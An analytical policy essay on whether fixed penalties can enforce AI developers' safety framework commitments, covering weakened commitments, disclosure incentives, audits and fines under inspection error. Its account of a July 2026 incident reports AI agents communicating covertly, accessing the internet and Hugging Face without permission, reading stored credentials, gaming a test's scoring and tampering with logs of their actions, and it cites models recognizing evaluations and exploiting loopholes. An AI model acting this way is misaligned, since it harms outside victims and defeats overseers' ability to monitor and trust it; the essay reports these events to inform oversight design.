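Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75 percent, weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. But developers also added 173 commitments, a third of them in a single revision by Meta. The additions and strengthened commitments slightly outnumber those 230 changes. These counts don't show whether the frameworks have become weaker overall, because losing one promise to halt a dangerous model may matter more than adding twenty about paperwork.

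By the strict measure, 70 percent of weakened commitments went unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. By the lenient measure, the figures were nearly the same, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when the commitment had been weakened. Zhu doesn't claim that they did this on purpose. The people who write lists of changes may be keener to describe what they added.

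Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of classification and for the checks on it, and nobody else classified the changes by hand. This is a weakness, particularly because Anthropic's framework is one of those he studied. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments, and their classifications differed from his mainly on whether changes were fully or only partly announced. Their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, compared with his 58 percent, so the precise figures are less certain than the overall pattern. The result also depends on how finely the text is divided, since the strict rate fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments.

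Some changes don't come with a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file under the same label. The original covered models that match the most advanced ones available, but the edited version covered only models that exceed them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise of this kind was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its safety procedures. In the second version, from October 2024, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision.

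Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would stop training other models of similar or greater capability until the security was ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise too. It now promises to delay development as needed only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead.

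This time Anthropic explained publicly that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable in the current environment. It would continue to set out the risks it thought the whole industry needed to address together. It also said it preferred to restructure the policy openly before its models reached the higher danger levels. This is a serious argument, since a promise to stop alone may achieve little if competitors carry on, and it is better for a company to withdraw a promise it expects to break than to break it. But the change also removed the pause in the circumstances where keeping it would disadvantage Anthropic most.

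The company cited competition, not fear of a fine, as its reason, and other developers have made similar changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk that competitors' models already pose. If competition weakens these promises, they would keep weakening even if California repealed its penalty.

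Zhu's figures don't show that the penalty made matters worse. Weakenings made up 78 percent of material changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 72 percent in revisions completed since. There were only a handful of revisions in each period, so the difference could easily be chance, and some developers may have weakened their commitments early because they expected the law. The worked example also suggests that a $1 million fine is too small to be worth avoiding, which is another reason not to expect an effect.

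One change looks like what a cautious lawyer might recommend. In December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, part of which follows SB 53 almost word for word. The Responsible Scaling Policy had included a plan for security audits that would test a sample of the company's controls and have well-known experts attack its systems. Zhu found that Anthropic removed this commitment from the policy in February. That leaves a more general statement in the compliance document that Anthropic regularly tests its security and has it independently reviewed. Anthropic's account of the revision didn't link the removal to the compliance document. If penalties applied only to compliance documents, developers would have a reason to keep them general and put their ambitious promises elsewhere.

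### Promising just enough to avoid a law

Penalties for broken promises give a developer a reason to publish as little as possible, but it might publish more to persuade legislators that they don't need to pass a stricter law. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two companies that compete for an investor's money while a regulator threatens to require full disclosure. Each company chooses how accurate its reports will be, from no better than a coin toss to completely reliable. The regulator carries out the threat only if investors would gain more from the new rule than it costs to introduce and enforce.

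Suppose full disclosure would be worth $100 million to investors and the rule would cost $30 million. Companies can prevent the rule by voluntarily disclosing enough to give investors $70 million of that benefit, because the remaining $30 million would not justify the cost. If the rule cost only $10 million, they would have to provide $90 million. Suijs and Wielhouwer find that in most cases companies disclose just enough to prevent the rule. Voluntary disclosure therefore improves as regulation gets cheaper, until companies can no longer prevent the rule.

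Often only one of the two companies has to improve its disclosure, and the other benefits without doing anything. When investments are more likely to fail than succeed, the company that discloses less does better. Each would therefore rather have the other improve its disclosure, and the attempt to avoid regulation may fail. When success is more likely, one company may disclose everything, which is more than it needs to. Investors can then do better than under regulation, because nobody has to pay for enforcement.

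The model fits some features of the AI industry. Anthropic has published redlines of five of its seven revisions while xAI has explained none of its own, yet both benefit if legislators conclude that the industry is open enough. But in the model, each company announces its disclosure policy once and keeps to it, whereas a real developer can publish a strong framework while a bill is under debate and soften it after the bill has failed.

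Threats have also failed. In 2007, a former head of the SEC urged hedge funds to become more open before the government forced them to. They didn't do enough, and new rules followed in the United States and Europe. In the Netherlands, a regulator encouraged property funds to agree on their own disclosure standards, on condition that 75 percent took part. Five years later, they had no satisfactory result.

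### Notice, delay, approval and minimum content

The mildest remedy is to make developers announce and explain their changes. SB 53 already requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a list of how and why the framework changed.

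These duties haven't obviously worked. By the strict measure, 60 percent of changes were silent in the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67 percent in the five completed since. Zhu argues that the duties require the wrong thing, because a developer can justify a revision in general terms without identifying the promises it weakened. Anthropic's explanation of its February 2026 revision, for example, ran to about 14,000 words, yet 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent by the strict measure.

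He proposes that developers should have to list every material change and its direction. A redline would be the simplest way to comply. In one small revision that he examined in full, Anthropic's redline marked all five material changes, while its written summaries did not mention two of them. But a redline also marks every new date and corrected word, and readers have to work out the direction of each change themselves. A list that gives the directions would be more useful, and anyone could check it against the two texts. Either would help critics notice when a developer weakens a promise, but neither would prevent it.

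A waiting period would make it more expensive for a developer to weaken a promise. If a developer has promised tests that take four weeks, and each week of delay costs it $10 million, it saves $40 million by rewriting the promise overnight. If the weaker text takes effect only after 90 days, waiting for it costs almost $130 million, so running the tests is cheaper. SB 53's 30-day period appears to work the other way, since a developer may be able to apply a weaker text for up to a month before it has to publish it.

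A waiting period protects a promise only if the developer can fulfill it in less time than the period lasts. If the promised safeguard took a year to build, the developer would still save money by rewriting the promise and waiting 90 days. The law would also have to let stronger commitments take effect at once, and some changes are hard to classify as stronger or weaker. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu examined, 54 strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. He classified these as weakened, and a law could do the same.

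Requiring outside approval, as for changes to consent decrees and FTC orders, would go further. A regulator could let developers strengthen their frameworks freely but require its consent for anything weaker. The workload would be manageable, since the revisions in Zhu's study weakened, removed or relocated an average of 19 commitments each. Deciding which changes to approve would be harder. Some tests become obsolete, and a regulator that refused to let a developer drop them would waste the developer's safety staff's time. A regulator with little expertise might approve whatever it received, and the developer could then point to that approval after an accident.

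Waiting periods and approval requirements also discourage firms from making promises, because they make promises harder to withdraw. With the $10 million fine in the worked example, the strong promise is worth $500,000 more to the developer than the weak one. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the twelve tests become obsolete and the developer has to spend $3 million on them while it waits for permission to stop, the strong promise costs it an extra $600,000 on average. That is enough to make the developer choose the weak promise from the start.

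Minimum content avoids this problem, because a firm can't decline to make a promise that the law requires. In the worked example, it would rule out the weak sentence. SB 53 sets a kind of minimum by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but a developer can address every subject with "as appropriate." A more useful minimum would specify the substance, such as a named executive responsible for risk or a yearly outside audit. Legislators could start from Stelling and colleagues' results, which show that at least one company has already published a fairly strong version of each of these commitments. They would still have to check that a company had kept the promise as well as published it.

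A common minimum would also answer Anthropic's objection to acting alone, at least among the companies that the law covers. Its main risk is that developers would promise only the minimum, since each extra promise would expose them to another fine. Legislators could reduce that risk by setting lower penalties for breaking extra promises. These penalties would have to be large enough to deter developers from breaking the promises, but small enough that developers would still make them.

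## Which AI safety commitments can be checked well enough to carry a fixed penalty?

If a law makes a developer promise a yearly outside audit, a regulator can fine the developer for skipping one only if it can prove that no audit took place. That is fairly easy to prove, but it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to test a model adequately. The table sorts some duties and promises by who could prove a breach.

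| Duty or promise | Who could prove a breach | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a changed framework, with reasons, within 30 days (SB 53) | Anyone | Dated copies of both texts |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days (SB 53) | The state, if it knows of the incident | The date the developer discovered it |
| Have an outside audit every year (G42) | An auditor or inspector with access | The contract and the audit report |
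| Discuss improvements to the framework at set intervals (Microsoft) | An auditor or inspector with access | Minutes of the discussion |
| Pause development "as appropriate" (wording common in frameworks) | Nobody, reliably | Agreement on when a pause was appropriate |
| Keep remaining risk "acceptable" (wording common in frameworks) | Nobody, reliably | Agreement on how much risk is acceptable |

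Publication is the easiest duty to check, provided somebody keeps the old versions. When Meta replaced its framework with an edited file under the same label, a reader without the original could not have spotted the change. Incident reporting is harder to check because the state can read the date on a report but needs information from inside the company to learn when staff discovered the incident. The state also won't notice that a report is missing if it doesn't know the incident happened.

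An auditor with access can establish whether a test took place, who approved the result and whether the test computers could reach the internet. A commitment is also easier to check if it sets a number. With a stored copy of the model, an auditor could have checked xAI's old limit on how often its models lied in the MASK test, but xAI replaced that limit with a standard that has no number to compare a result with.

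Access is much less helpful for judgments, because two honest experts could read all of a firm's records and still disagree. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often define their danger thresholds with words such as "severe", without attaching a measurable condition. Developers also tend to promise to develop safeguards without saying which ones. Even good test results may not settle whether the testing was adequate. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

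Courts face the same difficulty in ordinary accident law. Schwartz (1998) explains in *Legal Error* that a negligence rule doesn't specify what an injurer has to do, so a judge or jury has to work it out afterwards and may get it wrong.

Many promises can be checked only in part. If a firm promises to "run these twelve tests and release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable," an auditor can check whether it ran the tests but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A legislature could attach a fixed fine to only the promise to run the tests.

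### The fine when inspectors make mistakes

A regulator that can't tell compliance from breach will sometimes fine the wrong company. Let *g* be what a developer gains from a breach and *F* the fine. Let *pv* be the chance that a violator has to pay it, and *pc* the chance that a complier does. A developer that breaks its promise expects *g* − *pv* × *F*. One that keeps it expects to lose *pc* × *F*. Keeping the promise is at least as profitable when

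*F* ≥ *g* / (*pv* − *pc*)

The table applies this to a breach worth $100 million. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Duty | *pv* | *pc* | Smallest fine that deters | What a complier expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document by a set date | 0.95 | 0.01 | $106 million | $1 million |
| Run a named test | 0.40 | 0.05 | $286 million | $14 million |
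| Test adequately | 0.06 | 0.04 | $5 billion | $200 million |

In the last row, a compliant developer expects to lose twice as much as it would have gained from a breach. If the fine leads every developer to comply, every fine the regulator collects is wrongful. In an average year, one of 25 such developers would pay $5 billion for a breach it hadn't committed.

More inspections of the same quality wouldn't reduce compliers' expected losses. If the regulator doubled both chances in the last row, to 0.12 and 0.08, the necessary fine would fall to $2.5 billion, but a complier would still expect to lose $200 million. That expected loss depends on the ratio of the two chances, so it falls only when the evidence better distinguishes compliers from violators. A stricter standard of proof could achieve this. If it cut the chances to 0.03 and 0.01, the fine would stay at $5 billion and a complier's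 expected loss would fall to $50 million.

Ivan Png's *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986) analyzes courts that sometimes penalize compliers and sometimes miss violators. *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, by Chakraborty and McAfee, summarizes his result: the law needs a subsidy as well as a penalty to make potential injurers behave as society would like. For the duty to test adequately, the regulator could charge $4.8 billion to each developer its inspectors flag and pay $200 million to each one they don't. Violators would then lose $100 million on average, the same amount they gained by violating, and compliers would break even. For the duty to publish, the payment would be only about $1 million. A legislature is unlikely to approve paying $200 million to every AI developer that isn't flagged, especially since 94 percent of violators would receive the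 money too.

Chakraborty and McAfee also prove, more generally, that a penalty based on imperfect evidence can reproduce the right incentives if, and essentially only if, the evidence distinguishes the kinds of conduct that the penalty is meant to treat differently. If good and bad testing leave the same paperwork, *pv* equals *pc* and no fine is large enough. Their proof assumes that firms don't mind risk and can pay any penalty. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't pay a $5 billion fine. Breaking its promise to test adequately would raise its expected loss by only $20 million, less than the $100 million it would gain.

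### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is the best-documented case of a developer losing control of its models, and it gives some idea of how large *pv* might be. Most of the dates below come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the two warnings before July comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both articles draw on OpenAI's technical report.

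| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to agents using the board and let the evaluation continue |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
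| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises another alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that it was the attacker. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) relies on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. In his account, OpenAI investigated, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and learned that they had already been revoked. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has said that it found out from Hugging Face.

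OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) relays the findings of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. Engineers had seen the traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

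Hugging Face had servers to defend and a reason to publish what it found, but a breach without an outside victim is much less likely to come to light. Axios reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. The public knows this because OpenAI put it in the report, and there might have been nobody else to reveal it if the company hadn't.

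OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' actions, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. The organizations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack. They also corrected the usual account of the motive, finding that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make those answers pass as honest. An outsider with good access can evidently reconstruct what happened in great detail.

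OpenAI limited this access, though. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. OpenAI's own report omits the instructions that staff gave the agents, while Hugging Face's report includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI and California still disagree about how much the company has revealed about its other incidents, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this one was typical.

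The June 27 alert shows where a fixed penalty would be hard to apply. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, but OpenAI now says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If its framework had promised an adequate response to warnings, a court would have to decide what those staff should have understood that day. The court could probably settle the matter from the May logs if the promise had instead been to stop any evaluation in which an agent reached the internet without permission.

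### Effort moves to what inspectors can measure

If developers are fined only for breaches that inspectors can prove, they may neglect commitments that are harder to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and clear speech and writing. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and a bigger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the employer does best by paying a fixed wage that ignores measured performance.

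Suppose a safety team has 50 people. Thirty run the tests that the framework names, and 20 look for dangers that nobody has listed. If a late test costs the company $286 million and an undiscovered danger costs it nothing for years, a manager with a deadline will move some of the 20 to the named tests. Most developers may have few people looking for unlisted dangers to begin with, since Stelling and colleagues scored most of them near zero for their commitments to look for unknown risks.

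Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies imperfectly to companies. A developer with billions in revenue can hire another tester instead of moving someone from other work, so that work may suffer less than it would for a teacher with a fixed number of hours. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, and hiring is too slow to help in the weeks before a launch.

Two remedies also follow from the model. One is to give easily measured tasks to some people, under strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to others, under weak ones. A developer could separate its compliance team from its research team and agree not to divert money from the research budget before a deadline. An auditor could check whether it had done so.

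The other remedy is to restrict the activities that compete with the neglected task. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should limit an employee's outside activities most strictly when the main job is hard to measure. For a developer, careful testing competes mainly with launching early. A law could require four weeks between the end of testing and the release of a model. The developer would then gain less by rushing its judgments, and a regulator would only have to check two dates.

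### Reasons not to look

A duty to report problems can discourage a firm from finding them. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compare firms that must disclose what they know about their products' dangers with firms that may keep quiet. Mandatory disclosure is better for any given amount of knowledge, because customers can use the information. But firms that may keep quiet learn more, because they can investigate a product without having to publish bad news. Society can therefore be better off with voluntary disclosure.

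In an invented example, a developer can spend $1 million searching its old test records for AI incidents, with a 30 percent chance of finding one. Finding one would let it fix a weakness, which is worth $10 million to it. Without a duty to report, the developer gains $2 million on average by searching, so it searches. If it has to report what it finds, and the publicity costs it $20 million, it loses $4 million on average by searching, so it doesn't search. A heavier fine for failing to report known incidents wouldn't change that decision, because the fine wouldn't apply to incidents the developer hasn't found.

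According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, after OpenAI's disclosure Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. A less thorough search would have found fewer incidents and attracted less criticism. If California had fined developers for every incident they discovered late, Anthropic would have been fined because it searched.

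A discount for self-reported incidents would reduce this problem. A legislature could also require each developer to scan all its evaluation records every month, using a method the regulator has approved, and fix a penalty for each month the developer misses. An auditor can establish whether a scan took place, and a developer that found an incident would owe no fine for finding it.

### Fines for hiding the evidence

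For promises that are hard to check, a legislature could set fixed penalties for conduct that makes checking harder, such as false statements, refused access, missing records and late reports. Each is easier to prove than inadequate testing, though the rules would need careful drafting.

A false statement is easy to disprove when it is specific, such as "We completed the twelve tests on March 3." A statement like "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" is false only if the company believed otherwise, so firms facing a fine for false statements would prefer to make that kind. The law would therefore have to prescribe what a developer certifies, such as which tests it ran, on which version of the model, when, and with what results.

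California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests that a refusal of access is harder to prove than it seems. To impose a fixed penalty, a court would need a list of what a developer must hand over, such as transcripts, alerts and access logs, and a deadline for each. It would also need a quick way to settle claims that a document is confidential, because a developer with a good claim shouldn't have to pay a daily fine while the claim is being decided.

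The penalty for missing records has to be large enough that a developer doesn't gain by deleting them. In the earlier table, a developer that skipped a named test had a 40 percent chance of paying $286 million. If deleting the logs cut that chance to 5 percent, the same as for a developer that complied, it would save the developer $100 million on average. A separate fine of $106 million could deter the deletion if an auditor recognized missing logs 95 percent of the time and wrongly reported intact logs as missing 1 percent of the time.

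At AI companies, however, AI agents as well as employees may tamper with records. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents in the July attack ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A developer could therefore break a record-keeping rule even if no employee had touched a file. Copying the logs immediately to a system the agents can't reach would protect both the evidence and honest developers. Developers could be required to keep such a copy, with a fixed fine for failing to do so.

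The difficulty in penalizing late reports is deciding when the reporting period starts. If a 15-day period had applied to the events of that summer and had started with the June 27 alert, a report would have been due on July 12, while the attack was under way. If it had started when OpenAI found evidence of its own responsibility, the report would have been due on August 4. The second rule gives a company more time if it investigates slowly. A better rule would start the period at a logged event, such as an agent's first unauthorized connection to the internet, whether or not anyone had understood it. This rule would produce many false alarms, so the first report would have to be short, perhaps one line, with details to follow.

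Rosenbacke and colleagues propose records that would make even judgments partly checkable. A developer would write down who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still reverse it, all before releasing a model or letting its agents continue. A good public answer about who can stop a dangerous system would name a person, give a date and a number that somebody else can measure, and describe a stop that the company has used or tested under observation. Few frameworks come close to this standard. Stelling and colleagues found that the median developer scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and that it is often unclear who has the final say.

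A regulator could fine a developer for lacking such a record without judging whether the decision was right. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal is untested, though they point out that many older professions keep similar records. They say its main weakness is that a company might write down the objections after making the decision. An auditor could detect this from dated logs, but she couldn't tell from them that a developer's perfectly recorded tests were poor.

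### Audits, insiders, liability and bonds

#### Independent audits

A good audit makes violators more likely to be fined and compliers less likely. If it raised *pv* for a named test from 0.40 to 0.80 and cut *pc* from 0.05 to 0.02, the smallest fine that deters would fall from $286 million to $128 million, and a complier's expected loss from $14 million to under $3 million. The quality of an audit depends heavily on who decides what the auditor sees. METR and Redwood had excellent material, but for only seven days. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so evaluators could examine a warning in May without waiting for an attack in July. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, such evaluators can warn or publish but can't stop anything.

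The supply of competent auditors is another constraint. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until there are enough auditors, a law requiring an audit of every promise would mostly produce quick audits.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees see things that no auditor has asked about. OpenAI staff knew about the message board in May, and a protected channel to the state might have revealed it before the attack, although they didn't yet understand what they had seen. Protection from retaliation costs little and helps with every kind of promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose keeping internal objectors' names from the public, so that a junior employee could object without harming her career.

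Rewards for tips need more care. For a commitment to run named tests, a reward might raise the chance of fining a violator (*pv*) from 0.40 to 0.70, while mistaken tips raised the chance of fining a complier (*pc*) from 0.05 to 0.06. The necessary fine would then fall to $156 million and a complier's expected loss to about $9 million. For a commitment to test adequately, a reward could be worse than none, because good safety teams often argue about whether they have tested enough, and anyone who lost the argument could report the company in good faith. If *pv* rose from 0.06 to 0.30 and *pc* from 0.04 to 0.25, the fine would fall to $2 billion, but a complier's expected loss would rise from $200 million to $500 million. A state could avoid this by paying only for documents that prove a specific breach.

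#### Liability for harm

Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for whatever damage its models do, even if it was careful. A court has to establish the harm, its cause and its cost, but not whether the developer tested enough. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability also removes the difference between mandatory and voluntary disclosure, because customers who know they will be compensated have no reason to avoid a risky product. In the earlier example, if a weakness left unfixed would cost the developer an average of $30 million in compensation, searching its records would gain it $5 million even with the duty to report.

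According to Polinsky and Shavell, negligence liability doesn't have this advantage, because a firm that took proper care pays nothing and its customers still bear the risk. Negligence liability also brings back the question of what proper care would have been.

Strict liability suits an attack like the one in July, where the victim could identify the damage. It still depends on somebody tracing the attack to the right company, and in July OpenAI did that itself. Liability is much weaker for a catastrophe. If a developer with $100 billion in assets caused $1 trillion of harm, it could pay for at most a tenth of it, and the payment would come too late for anyone who had died. The frameworks are mostly about risks of this size.

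#### Bonds

A bond can help when a developer might be unable to pay a penalty, because the state holds the money from the beginning. But it doesn't improve the evidence of a violation, so a regulator that misjudges whether testing was adequate would take deposits from the wrong companies as often as it would fine them. A bond works better with a trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a developer's agents entering another organization's computers without permission. It also costs money for developers that comply. If a $1 billion deposit earned 4 percent a year and the developer's capital cost 10 percent, the bond would cost $60 million a year even if the developer never lost control of an agent. A large company could afford that, but a small one might give up on building frontier models.

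### Should opaque duties carry heavy sanctions anyway?

The promises that nobody can check are often the most important. Publishing a safety framework late harms hardly anyone, whereas a model that its developer wrongly judged safe might help someone build a weapon. If skipping careful tests raised the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one in a thousand, the expected harm would be $500 million, five times the developer's gain in the earlier examples. A wrongful fine, by contrast, moves money from a company to the treasury, where the public can still use it. On that reasoning, a society might accept many wrongful fines to prevent one disaster.

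Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory partly supports this argument. A legislature worried that developers will neglect duties it can't measure can either weaken the penalties on the measurable ones or find some incentive for the rest. Heavy penalties for bad judgment would at least give the 20 people looking for unlisted dangers an argument to use when a manager wanted to reassign them.

But the argument assumes that the fine changes what developers do, and with evidence this poor it may not. The fine has to be $5 billion because the evidence barely distinguishes good testing from bad. Officials and judges would hesitate to demand that much on such evidence. If they brought half as many cases against both violators and compliant developers, the necessary fine would double to $10 billion, and they would hesitate even more. Developers could also spend on whatever impresses a court, such as expert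 opinions that their tests were adequate, which might reduce the chance of a fine more than better tests would.

A developer that expects to lose $200 million a year to wrongful fines may stop making frontier models. Small companies and careful ones would probably leave first, since their profits are lower. The developers that stayed would have a strong incentive to make their promises vaguer.

Fixing the amount makes these problems worse. A court with discretion can impose a smaller penalty when the evidence is weak, or order a developer to repeat its tests without fining it. If the court must either impose $5 billion or acquit, it will acquit in most doubtful cases. Letting officials adjust the penalty also lets them settle for too little, but it has a benefit when deciding whether a developer kept its promise requires judgment, which it doesn't have when the developer has missed a deadline.
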